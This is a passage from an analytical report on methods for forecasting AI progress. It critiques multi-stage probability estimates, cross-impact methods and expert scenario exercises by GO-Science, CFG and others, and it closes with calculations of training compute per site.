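Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named this kind of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account. Yudkowsky argues that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. In his view, even those who know better don't adjust far enough, because imagining that four surprising things have happened changes their minds less than seeing them happen would. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, and they avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can push the final probability as low as they like by adding stages.

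Lowering the estimate for each step out of caution can make the combined estimate much too low. If ten steps each really have a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed 35% of the time, but a forecaster who gives each step 80% will estimate 11%.

One of Yudkowsky's two main examples was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. The other was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work. But he accepted that it is hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier stages have succeeded, and that the first version of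 his estimate was badly put together, with categories of "other" failure adding up to 75%.

Kaufman defended the general approach by comparing it to conversion funnels, in which a company estimates how many visitors will get through each step of a purchase. He says these estimates do pretty well. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody has records of worlds that reached the fifth step towards transformative AGI. A company has records of the people who reached each step of a purchase, so its later percentages are automatically conditional on the earlier steps.

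When the argument came up again in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Kaufman said it had been premature to declare a fallacy based on two examples, and asked for more. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) disagrees, claiming that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. Neither side had the evidence to settle this, which would require many multi-stage forecasts with known outcomes to compare with forecasts of the same events that people made without splitting them into stages.

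Listing many routes to an outcome can create the opposite error and make the estimated probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true probability of each is 5%, that chance falls to 40%, and if the routes also share a cause of failure, it could be as low as 5%.

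### Were the conditions right, and were all ten steps required?

One commenter found a fault in how the 30% risk of derailment by war was conditioned on earlier steps. The estimate rested largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is concentrated. But an earlier step already assumes massive growth in chip production, and in such a world Taiwan would probably matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on where factories are today. This is the under-adjustment that Yudkowsky described, which they had been trying to avoid. The commenter also suspected that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots were all aspects of one underlying trend, in which case success at one should greatly raise the odds of the others.

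The same commenter noticed that the list contained five events that could delay AGI and none that could speed it up. He proposed three that could, such as an international race towards AGI, and gave each a 5% chance of making AGI arrive on time when it would otherwise be late. This raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. The authors conceded that it was very reasonable to allow for such events and that doing so gave much higher numbers.

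The 14% is also questionable because the calculation treats the three rescues as independent. If they all had the same cause, the total would be about 5%. A world missing several of the first five steps would also need a very large push, and the commenter said that rescue might be harder than derailment. Still, his calculation shows that a very low estimate is fragile when a forecaster has left out even unlikely alternatives.

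Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by calculating the chance that all five are above their own means. That gives 1/2⁵, about 3%, but the right answer is 50%, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value of another. For instance, very efficient algorithms could make AI cheap enough to run even on expensive chips.

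Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. This doesn't answer the objection, as Christiano pointed out. If the five quantities are independent, the conditional probability at every step is exactly 50%, and 3% is exactly the chance that all five are above their means. It is a correct answer to the wrong question. (Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after finding that the section on running costs did allow for AI far more efficient than the brain. He still couldn't tell what some of the other numbers were meant to measure.)

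Christiano's remarks on robots show why forecasters need to specify a full configuration before assigning probabilities to a list of required steps. He argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. So the meaning and probability of "cheap, good robots" depend on how capable the AI is. The authors thought existing bodies were too poor for most jobs, even with human-level AI controlling them. They noted that few companies use remotely operated robots, though plenty of people would steer one for a dollar an hour. That is decent evidence about human-level AI, but Christiano had a more capable AI in mind.

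A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the quantities themselves, such as the computation a task needs and the price of computation, and then calculating how often their combination meets the $25 limit. Separate thresholds are safe only for components that no other component can replace.

### Cross-impact analysis

Futures researchers have worked on dependence between events since the 1960s. In *cross-impact analysis*, a forecaster lists events, gives each a starting probability, and estimates how the outcome of one would change the odds of another. The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* describes how the first computer programs, which Gordon and Hayward presented in 1968, used these estimates. A program picked an event at random, determined whether it happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. It repeated this until every event was settled, which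 completed one "play". The program ran many plays and counted the results.

The order of events causes a subtle problem. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 50% probability that chips become cheap and a 40% probability that firms start to run large teams of agents. The forecaster thinks the second probability is 70% if chips become cheap and 10% if they don't. When the program determines the chip outcome first, both events happen in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of plays.

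When the program determines agents first, it needs the probability of cheap chips given that firms run large agent teams. A forecaster might reason that teams have no effect on chip prices and leave the figure at 50%. Both events then happen in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of these plays, and the average over random orders is 27.5%, when it should be 35%. Large agent teams are evidence of cheap chips even if they don't cause them, and the forecaster's own numbers imply that chips are cheap in 87.5% of the worlds where firms run such teams. The forecaster should either supply figures that are consistent in both directions or make the program determine causes before effects.

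Ten events form 90 ordered pairs, while a complete table of their joint probabilities would need 1,023 separate numbers. Working with pairs therefore saves a lot of effort, but it cannot represent every kind of dependence. In the earlier example of a budget for any two of three components, each component makes each of the others more likely. After two successes, a program that relied on pairs would raise the odds of the third, even though they should drop to zero.

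### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method in 2006 that does without probabilities, and later gave it a book, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from the Stuttgart research centre where he developed it, the method suits topics that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work out in their heads. Researchers use it mostly for energy, climate and sustainability. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains the main ingredient, a matrix of judgements about how strongly each option of one component promotes or inhibits each option of another. (In this literature, components are "descriptors" and options are "states".)

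Each row of this invented matrix shows one option's influence on the options in the columns, on a scale from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes).

| Influence of | Chips: scarce | Chips: plentiful | Agents: one | Agents: many | Approval: each step | Approval: spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plentiful chips | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
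| Many agents | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Approval of each step | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | | |
| Spot checks | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |

The judgements assume, for example, that a person who has to approve every step can't keep up with many agents, and that the revenue from many agents pays for more chip factories.

To test a configuration, the analyst adds up the influences on each option from the options chosen for the other components. The configuration is *consistent* if, for every component, the chosen option has a total at least as high as its rivals. Take plentiful chips, many agents and approval of each step. The total for many agents is 2 − 3 = −1, and for one agent it is −2 + 3 = +1, so the configuration fails. Of the eight configurations, three pass:

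- scarce chips, one agent, approval of each step
- plentiful chips, one agent, approval of each step
- plentiful chips, many agents, spot checks

With plentiful chips, two outcomes are stable, and which one occurs may depend on timing. A company that starts with many agents and approval of each step could reach a consistent configuration either by cutting the number of agents to suit the approvals or by relaxing the approvals to suit the agents. One judgement can also change which configurations are consistent. If approval of each step promotes a single agent by only +1 and inhibits many agents by only −1, the second configuration is no longer consistent and two remain.

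Cross-consistency assessment, the pairwise step in morphological analysis, tests whether two options can occur together. Cross-impact balances are used to judge whether a whole combination would tend to last, by adding up opposing pressures. This takes more work because each pair of options needs a score for influence in each direction, so the 12 pairs in the example need 24 scores.

A forecaster shouldn't remove configurations from the feasible set just because they fail the consistency test. The combination of scarce chips and many agents fails, but one rich developer could still buy enough chips to run a large team of agents, and that team might set the upper limit on capability. The method is more useful for judging which configurations will be common. Even then it gives no probabilities, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether ten linked steps have a 0.6% or a 60% chance.

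### Why tightly connected designs improve slowly

The connections between components may also affect how quickly a technology improves, and so the odds that it will be cheap enough by a given date. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version published in 2011) presents a simple model of how these connections affect the rate of improvement.

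In the model, a technology has $n$ components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component alters the costs of $d$ components, itself and $d-1$ others. An inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all $d$, and keeps the change only if their sum is lower than before. The higher the parameter $\gamma$, the harder it is to find cheap versions of a single component.

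With one component and $\gamma = 1$, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and every new cost in that range is equally likely. If the current cost is $c$, the chance that a new draw beats it is also $c$, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore $c \times c/2$. Progress slows as the cost drops, and after $t$ attempts the average cost is $1/(1+t)$. When $d$ components change together, all the new costs have to be low at once. At low costs, halving the combined cost of the group makes the next success not twice but $2^d$ times less likely. In the long run, cost follows a power law:

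$$c(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma d^{*}}.$$

Here $d^*$ is the "design complexity", which equals $d$ if every component affects the same number of others. Halving the cost requires $2^{\gamma d^*}$ times as many total attempts. With $\gamma = 1$, that is twice as many for isolated components but eight times as many if each change affects three. The number of components $n$ does not affect this long-run rate, though a larger $n$ prolongs the slow start.

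If components differ in how many others they affect, the slowest component to improve limits how fast the whole design improves. A component can improve when inventors change it directly or when they change another component that affects it, and its best chance comes from the change that disturbs the fewest components. If $d_i^{\min}$ is the number of components that this change disturbs for component $i$, then $d^*$ is the largest $d_i^{\min}$ in the design.

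Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model changes the costs of the model, the harness and the tools, a new harness changes the costs of the harness and the tools, and a new tool changes only its own cost. The values of $d_i^{\min}$ are 3, 2 and 1, so $d^* = 3$. If a standard interface let developers swap models without changing anything else, the model's value would fall to 1 and the harness would become the bottleneck, with $d^* = 2$. Halving the cost would then take 4 times as many attempts, rather than 8 times as many. A single bottleneck also makes progress uneven. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, one hard-to-change component came to dominate the cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply.

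The model assumes that inventors learn nothing from past attempts and that the connections between components never change, although real engineers often make progress by redesigning those connections. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this model and its predecessors ignore the exchange between science and technology. The model works for any measure that adds up across components, as costs do. AI test scores generally don't add up this way, so the model is better suited to the price of running an AI system than to what the system can do.

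The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than the explanation for it. McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against simulations of the same model and showed rough power laws in the historical costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. Studies of many technologies commonly report that cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which would fit $\gamma d^* \approx 3$. But that value could come from three connected components of ordinary difficulty or from isolated components that are three times as hard to improve.

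To separate these explanations, researchers would have to map the connections in many technologies and check whether the more interconnected ones improved more slowly. McNerney and colleagues proposed this test but did not carry it out. They noted that $\gamma$ is hard to measure, that there is no agreed way to count attempts, and that $d^*$ depends on how finely the analyst divides the technology. Two analysts could therefore predict different rates of progress for the same system if one treats the harness as a single component and the other splits it into twenty.

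## Expert panels that have mapped possible AI futures

The way one analyst divides up a system can change the forecast, so several organisations have asked groups of experts to help map the possible futures of AI. Three published enough detail for outsiders to check the method. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed AI researchers and risk analysts for *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 70 experts, starting in 2023, for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built its own scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and had 20 experts comment on the drafts.

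| Exercise | Components | Possible combinations | What the experts did | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | rated each option separately | 4 |
| GO-Science, 2023 | 5 | 32 | joined workshops, reviewed drafts, voted | 5 |
| CFG | 9 | 512 | commented on drafts | 5, each with two endings |

All three miscount their own lists. Kilian and colleagues report 47 options, but the numbers they multiply to get 15,116,544 add up to 46. GO-Science reports 27 "sub-uncertainties" but lists 28, and CFG reports 25 initial parameters but lists 22. Only the first error matters much below.

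### Rating options one at a time

Kilian and colleagues, all at the US National Intelligence University, wanted to map the risks of advanced AI. The components of their map include how capable AI becomes, how suddenly it gets there, who develops it first and how strong international governance is. They thought AI was too contested a subject for the usual small group of experts, so they approached people at universities and AI companies, on alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, and judging impact required more speculation.

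Respondents rated each option on its own. These are the average ratings for four of the components, on a scale of 0 to 100, with impact in brackets.

| Component | Likelihood (impact) of each option | Sum of likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | low 27 (41); moderate 62 (47); many interacting AI systems 66 (32); human-level general AI 51 (74) | 206 |
| Paradigm | current methods 50 (76); new methods 60 (34); a hybrid 72 (42) | 182 |
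| Transition | slow 33 (20); moderate, uncontrolled 55 (60); moderate, competitive 55 (50); fast 45 (88) | 188 |
| Timeline | under 20 years 42 (78); 20 to 40 years 66 (59); over 40 years 43 (34) | 151 |

Kilian and colleagues sometimes write the ratings as percentages, but they can't be probabilities, because the ratings for the timeline options sum to 151. The first two options overlap, since one covers the years before 2040 and the other starts in 2035, but far too little to explain that sum. Respondents were told to judge every option independently and to treat the task as a ranking, so the high sum is not their mistake.

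The order of the ratings is more useful. Respondents thought a hybrid of current and new methods was more likely to produce advanced general AI than current methods alone, and they rated a fast takeoff less likely than either moderate one. They gave fast takeoff the highest impact rating, followed by an AI arms race (86) and AI systems that seek influence (84). They gave the highest likelihood rating (78) to advanced AI first appearing in the US, Western Europe or a close ally. Ratings varied more among people who described their own knowledge as basic. Kilian and colleagues think experience makes people more moderate, though people who work in a field may also give similar ratings because they read the same things.

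Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of options by averaging the two options' likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 51 and a moderate competitive takeoff 55, so the pair scores 53. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair could be at most 51% likely, because a combination can't be more likely than its less likely part (the Fréchet upper bound). The average of two unequal numbers is always above the smaller one, so the method breaks this limit for every pair with unequal ratings.

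Averaging doesn't rule out contradictory pairs either. The survey defines low capability as marginal progress beyond the systems of 2022, and fast takeoff as a leap from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These can't both happen, yet the pair's average likelihood is 36. A slow transition that ends with a lone developer making the breakthrough averages only 32, although it is possible and resembles one of the study's final scenarios. The averages also don't account for interactions between options, so replacing a slow transition with a fast one adds 6 points to a pair's likelihood whatever the other option is.

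Cross-consistency assessment should have caught the contradictions. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs of options remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 options in 14 components form only 981 pairs across different components. Adding the three superintelligence scenarios from the appendix as a fifteenth component gives 1,119, one short of the reported total. If they counted this way, the assessment removed essentially nothing except pairs of options within the same component.

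### What correlated ratings can show

Kilian and colleagues looked for dependence between components by averaging the ratings within each one, so that slow, moderate and fast takeoffs became a single "transition" score, and then correlating the averages. The highest correlation, 0.994, is between the dominant class of risk and the main technical safety problem. Race dynamics and type of developer correlate at 0.993, and accelerants (whatever speeds AI up) and international governance at −0.9.

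Averaging each person's likelihood ratings across the options hides which options they consider likely. If three options exclude each other and cover every case, a careful respondent's probabilities add up to 100% and average 33.3%, whether that person expects a slow takeoff or a fast one. Every careful respondent would have the same average, so there would be no variation to correlate. The averages can vary only if the options overlap or leave gaps, or if people's ratings don't add up to 100%. A high correlation may then just mean that some people give higher ratings than others in general.

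Correlations between single options avoid this problem. For example, fast takeoff correlates negatively with a timeline of over 40 years, as one would expect. But a correlation between people's ratings doesn't show that the events depend on each other. If three experts all believe that events A and B are independent, but the first gives each event a 20% chance, the second 50% and the third 80%, their ratings will still correlate perfectly.

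Someone who doesn't know which of the three experts to trust learns a little about B from seeing A happen, because A is evidence for the third expert's view. If they trust each expert equally, the chance of both events is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64)/3 = 31%, against 25% under independence. The correlation between the events is therefore 0.24, far below the correlation of 1 between the ratings. Events can also be perfectly correlated when the ratings show no correlation. If every expert is sure that A and B will either both happen or both fail to happen, and gives each a 50% chance, the events have a correlation of 1, but the ratings don't vary, so their correlation is undefined.

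It is also unclear what data went into the calculation. People's answers to different survey questions almost never correlate at 0.994, so the figures may come from averages or from very few data points. The averaged pair scores would be an especially bad choice. Any two options' scores against the same list of partners differ by a constant, so they correlate at exactly 1 by construction. (The negative correlations show that this can't be the whole explanation.)

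These correlations, then, might show which opinions go together, but none of them can show how one development would change the odds of another. Kilian and colleagues found two "communities" of options in their data that plausibly describe two schools of thought, one leaning towards slow takeoffs and widely distributed AI, the other towards fast takeoffs and centralised AI.

The four final scenarios come from another calculation, a clustering algorithm that groups pairs with similar scores, even if they have nothing else in common. The "Emergence" scenario combines a fast takeoff, an arms race, centralised development and arrival within 20 years. These could well occur together, but the algorithm would also group them simply because respondents gave all four an impact of 75 or more.

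Kilian and colleagues had enough respondents to ask about pairs directly. Three judgements on each of the 981 pairs would have required each of the 79 respondents to judge 38 pairs, fewer than the 46 options they rated. These questions would have been harder, though, and some people would have dropped out.

### Packing many uncertainties into a few axes

GO-Science limited the number of possible futures by grouping its sub-uncertainties into five axes: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Each axis has two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting.

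The grouping excluded far more than the screening did. If each of 27 sub-uncertainties had two outcomes, there would be about 134 million combinations. The axes reduce these to 32 because all the sub-uncertainties on an axis change together. At the low end of the capability axis, AI only responds to requests and humans oversee it. At the high end, it is an early form of general AI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. This leaves out a highly capable system that acts only when asked. Open access likewise goes with low investment per model and low computing requirements, which leaves out an expensive model that a government pays for and gives away.

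GO-Science calls the axes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and says it brought the detail back when writing the scenarios. By then it had already cut the 32 combinations to five, so the detail could only enrich those five scenarios, not restore a combination that the axes had ruled out.

The methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs that the team judged incompatible, so outsiders can't challenge them individually. Very few judgements may have been decisive. Suppose each axis has one troublesome outcome, and the troublesome outcome on each axis conflicts with the one on the next axis. These four conflicts would leave exactly 13 of the 32 combinations. (The actual conflicts may have been different.)

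GO-Science scored the final scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis. None scores above 3 for global cooperation, because the exercise was meant to test policies against difficult futures and GO-Science deliberately avoided largely benign scenarios. It also left out new action by the UK government, so that officials could try out their own. A forecaster therefore can't take the absence of a future from the set as a sign that the experts thought it unlikely.

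GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) revised the axes after peer review. It separates labour displacement from adoption, so the level of AI use no longer stands in for its effect on jobs. This allows for scenarios such as "Augmented Growth", in which AI is widely used but many workers keep their jobs or find new ones. The number of axes rises to six, each scored from 1 to 5. The method chapter gives no new count of combinations or new shortlist. Scores are relative to 2026, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of that year.

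The other main change went in the opposite direction. GO-Science moved "constraints", such as limits on computing power and data, from the ownership axis to the capability axis because they have "a more direct correlation" with capability. That is probably true, but putting constraints and capability on one axis treats the correlation as perfect, so the axis can no longer represent a future with plentiful computing power and slow progress.

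Computing power also limits how much people can *use* AI, whatever its capability. In "Augmented Growth", a shortage of computing power is one reason humans stay involved in most tasks. GO-Science acknowledges that the computing power, energy and infrastructure needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures. If computing power had been given its own axis, the experts could have considered both effects.

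The 2026 scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. GO-Science lists this as a limitation, since legal, organisational or cultural barriers could keep adoption low. The 2023 set included such a case, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use.

### Implausible futures and uninteresting ones

CFG first listed parameters that could influence major decisions about AI, then kept nine that it considered as causally independent of each other as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question about the future:

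- Can AI agents reliably do multi-step tasks common in low-to-average-paying jobs?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Are there guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too advanced for humans to give it accurate feedback?
- Is the US lead over China narrow?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- Are the weights of a very large model (the numbers that make up the trained model) public?
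- Have the US and China both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Is there a binding international agreement that restricts AI development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG published four rules for discarding some of them.

| Discarded combination | CFG's reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | alignment matters less if AI is less capable | relevance |
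| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | misuse scenarios are more useful for policy | relevance |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | the first two can't both be true while companies lead AI development | implausibility |
| Escalated US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | AI would not become such a security priority without automated research | implausibility |

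Applying all four rules leaves 210 combinations. The two implausibility rules alone would leave 336, so the relevance rules remove another 126 that CFG had not called implausible. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the final scenarios as starting points for policy planning, chosen "not only for plausibility". CFG doesn't treat the 210 as the set of feasible combinations, and it would be a mistake for a forecaster to do so.

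A quick way to check a set of exclusions is to see whether it allows the present situation. The first relevance rule fails this check because it discards futures in which AI has not made AI research three times faster and nobody knows how to align systems beyond human supervision. Both conditions held when CFG finished its work in April 2025. Taken literally, the rule also means that somebody has solved alignment in every remaining future without automated research. If a question doesn't matter in some futures, the analyst should merge its answers there into one, as Ritchey recommends for options that make no difference.

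The rules also skew the set towards rapid progress. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated AI research, compared with 168 (80%) of the 210 that remain. CFG gave its scenarios no probabilities, so it never claimed that this share showed how likely rapid progress is, but readers might still interpret it that way.

The open-weight rule contains an error. CFG explains that it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because futures with misuse matter more for policy. But the printed rule removes open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, the futures where misuse is most likely. It should remove the ones with adequate guardrails. Both versions leave 210 combinations, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error, but 70 of the 210 would be different. The guardrail question is also a poor guide to this kind of misuse, because CFG's definition covers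 closed models and biological design tools.

The front-runner rule depends on what a "narrow" lead means, and CFG defines it in two opposite ways. In its list of parameters, a lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone, would contradict that definition with or without an agreement, so the rule would remove only futures with a front-runner from somewhere else. In the explanation of the rule, however, a narrow lead means that the US is *at least* a year ahead. An American company that is a year ahead of all its rivals easily meets both conditions, so on this reading the rule removes one of the more natural futures on the list.

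The rivalry rule doesn't have this problem, but its premise is debatable. Governments could launch enormous AI projects because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it. Marking such cases "unlikely" would fit better than excluding them completely.

CFG also didn't question why, in 84 of the 210 survivors, AI makes AI research three times faster while agents still can't reliably do ordinary multi-step office tasks. This is possible, since AI is often much better at code than at other work, but it is odd enough to deserve a comment.

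Automated research appears in two of the four rules, so the nine parameters were not as free to combine as CFG had hoped. To keep the parameters causally independent, CFG had also dropped ten others that it considered too far "upstream", including chip supply, training data and information security. Without chip supply, for instance, the list can't show that a chip shortage would make both automated research and a very large open-weight model less likely.

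The expert comments were useful later. CFG had first assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict. After some experts argued that the rivals might act more cautiously, it added an ending with a long stand-off between several powers. An analyst working alone could easily have missed this possibility, and counting combinations would not have revealed it.

### Asking about pairs directly

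A panel can judge dependence between options directly even when the list is as long as Kilian's. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) models world crises up to 2040 using 45 options in 11 components, which make 4.05 million combinations. The team directly judged how the options influence each other, and its cross-impact balance analysis found very few stable combinations. If the options are spread fairly evenly across the components, judging every influence in both directions takes about 1,800 judgements, which is a lot of work but practical for a funded team.

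Language models can do part of this work. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built scenarios for human technology over the next 1,000 years to help astronomers think about what alien technology might look like from a distance. They had Anthropic's model Claude first assess whether each pair of options was consistent, with short arguments for and against. The researchers then reviewed the arguments, corrected them where necessary and gave each pair a final score from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency).

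They did this for two lists. The first covered economics, politics and society and had 16 combinations and 20 pairs. Ruling out 8 of the pairs left 3 combinations. The second covered technology and had 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Ruling out 50 of the pairs left 11 combinations. Both lists pass the check that CFG's rules fail, because each keeps the combination that describes the present-day world.

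The second list included only pairs that scored 3, while the first also included pairs that scored 2. The stricter threshold helped keep the number of scenarios manageable, but a forecaster looking for the upper limit of capability shouldn't use it, because somebody might still build a system whose parts fit together only moderately well.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them significant time but made some erroneous assessments. They don't say how many, so it is hard to know how far to trust the method. They also saw Claude's arguments before they decided, and a fluent argument for the wrong answer can be persuasive. If the researchers first rated a sample of pairs without Claude, they could measure how often it was wrong and how often it changed their minds.

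*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a preprint about scenarios for cutting carbon emissions and similar transitions, uses an AI model to play the experts. These simulated experts agree on the components, the options and the interactions between them. A cross-impact balance analysis then generates consistent pathways and tests them with random shocks. Simulation would make it easy to repeat the exercise many times, which human panels rarely do. But experts simulated by one model are likely to share its blind spots, including any components it leaves out.

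### How little the lists specify about AI systems

These panels hardly describe AI systems at all, which is a more basic limitation for someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do. Of Kilian and colleagues' 14 components, only the paradigm is clearly about how developers build the system. The accelerants touch on computing power and data, and one of the capability options describes many interacting AI systems. The remaining components mostly concern timing, politics, risks and safety.

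The first GO-Science exercise lists "system design and complexity" as one sub-uncertainty under ownership and access. CFG asks whether the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public, which at least specifies a size. It also estimated the largest training run in each scenario, growing at first by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest. But it based these figures partly on the stories it had already written, so they illustrate the scenarios but aren't evidence for them.

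None of the three scenario sets has a separate component for tools, memory, running time or the number of copies working together. At the start of this report, one forecaster imagined a lone model and another imagined a thousand copies with a week to work. Those two could choose the same scenario from any of these sets and still disagree.

All three list capability itself in some form, so the configuration already includes the score that a forecaster wants to estimate. That is reasonable for asking what society should do about very capable AI, but the scenarios can't then be used to forecast how capable AI will be, because the organisers chose the capability levels when they drew up the list.

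*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), organises its scenarios more directly, by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It includes variations on each and describes the results using the OECD's own capability indicators. Because the rate of progress is the single main component, there are no combinations to screen and no hidden dependence between axes. It should also be fairly easy to tell in 2030 which of the four came closest. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios are organised similarly, with two in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off.

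The drawback is that very different systems can fit the same rate of progress. Progress might stall because of a chip shortage, which could also leave too few chips to run existing models in large numbers. Or it might stall because larger training runs no longer help much, in which case there could be enough chips to run thousands of copies of a model. Both futures would count as stalled, but teams of agents might be far more capable in the second.

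Hobbs and Docherty contributed to CFG's scenarios, and CFG cites the UK exercise as support for its choice of method, so the similarities between these exercises are not independent confirmation. None of the exercises has shown that its panel can forecast well, though most weren't trying to.

Panels still seem a sensible way to estimate the circumstances of AI, such as who will own the best systems, who will have access and which rules will apply, because these questions require judgment and people from different fields notice different possibilities. Organisers could also ask about system design, for example whether any company will run a thousand copies of its best model on one project for a week by 2028. An engineer on the panel would probably start by calculating how many chips that would take.

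## Calculated limits on what can be built and run

Running a thousand copies of a frontier model for a week would take a few hundred chips, on the rough assumptions worked through below. The largest data centre has the computing power of about a million chips, so hardware doesn't rule out that system even in 2026. Other systems do run into limits, and how long a limit lasts depends on its cause. The speed of light is a permanent limit, a power shortage lasts until someone builds more power stations, and a company can quickly reverse its own safety policy. A forecaster who rules out a configuration should therefore also record what would make it possible, and roughly when.

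### Physical and logical limits

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of fundamental limit on artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The right-hand column below, on systems expected by 2030, is not from the paper.

| Limit | Example | Effect this decade |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | speed of light; minimum energy for erasing information | signal delay matters in training; the energy minimum doesn't |
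| Real time | organisms and economies change at their own pace | strong for research that needs experiments |
| Physical manipulation | building things takes time, energy and materials | strong for chips, power stations and robots |
| Ignorance | measurements have finite precision | strong for predicting weather or people |
| Complexity | exact solutions to some problems take impractically long | weak where good approximations exist |
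| Logic | no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | very weak for most practical work |

Some of these limits, such as the minimum energy needed for computation, are far from what current hardware can reach. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, the chip would be using more than two million times the minimum. If efficiency kept improving at its recent rate of about 28% a year, chips would take about 60 years to reach the minimum.

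Most of the six limits restrict what a system can achieve rather than which systems people can build, so they affect the scores more than the feasible set. They still leave a wide range of scores possible. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large to search, but programs already play far better than any human. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from their list whether an ASI could, for instance, cure ageing. The limits on real time and physical manipulation matter more this decade. An AI system might propose a drug in an hour, but it would still have to wait for the clinical trial.

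### How much computation one site can provide

The computation available for training is the product of four numbers:

$$C = N \times f \times u \times T.$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $f$ is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the utilisation (the share of that speed that training achieves), and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

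Meta's training of Llama 3.1 suggests that a realistic figure for utilisation is about 40%. According to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, Meta trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ operations in that time.

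The largest site in 2026 is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI projected in June that it would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation would give

$$1.1\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 3.8\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

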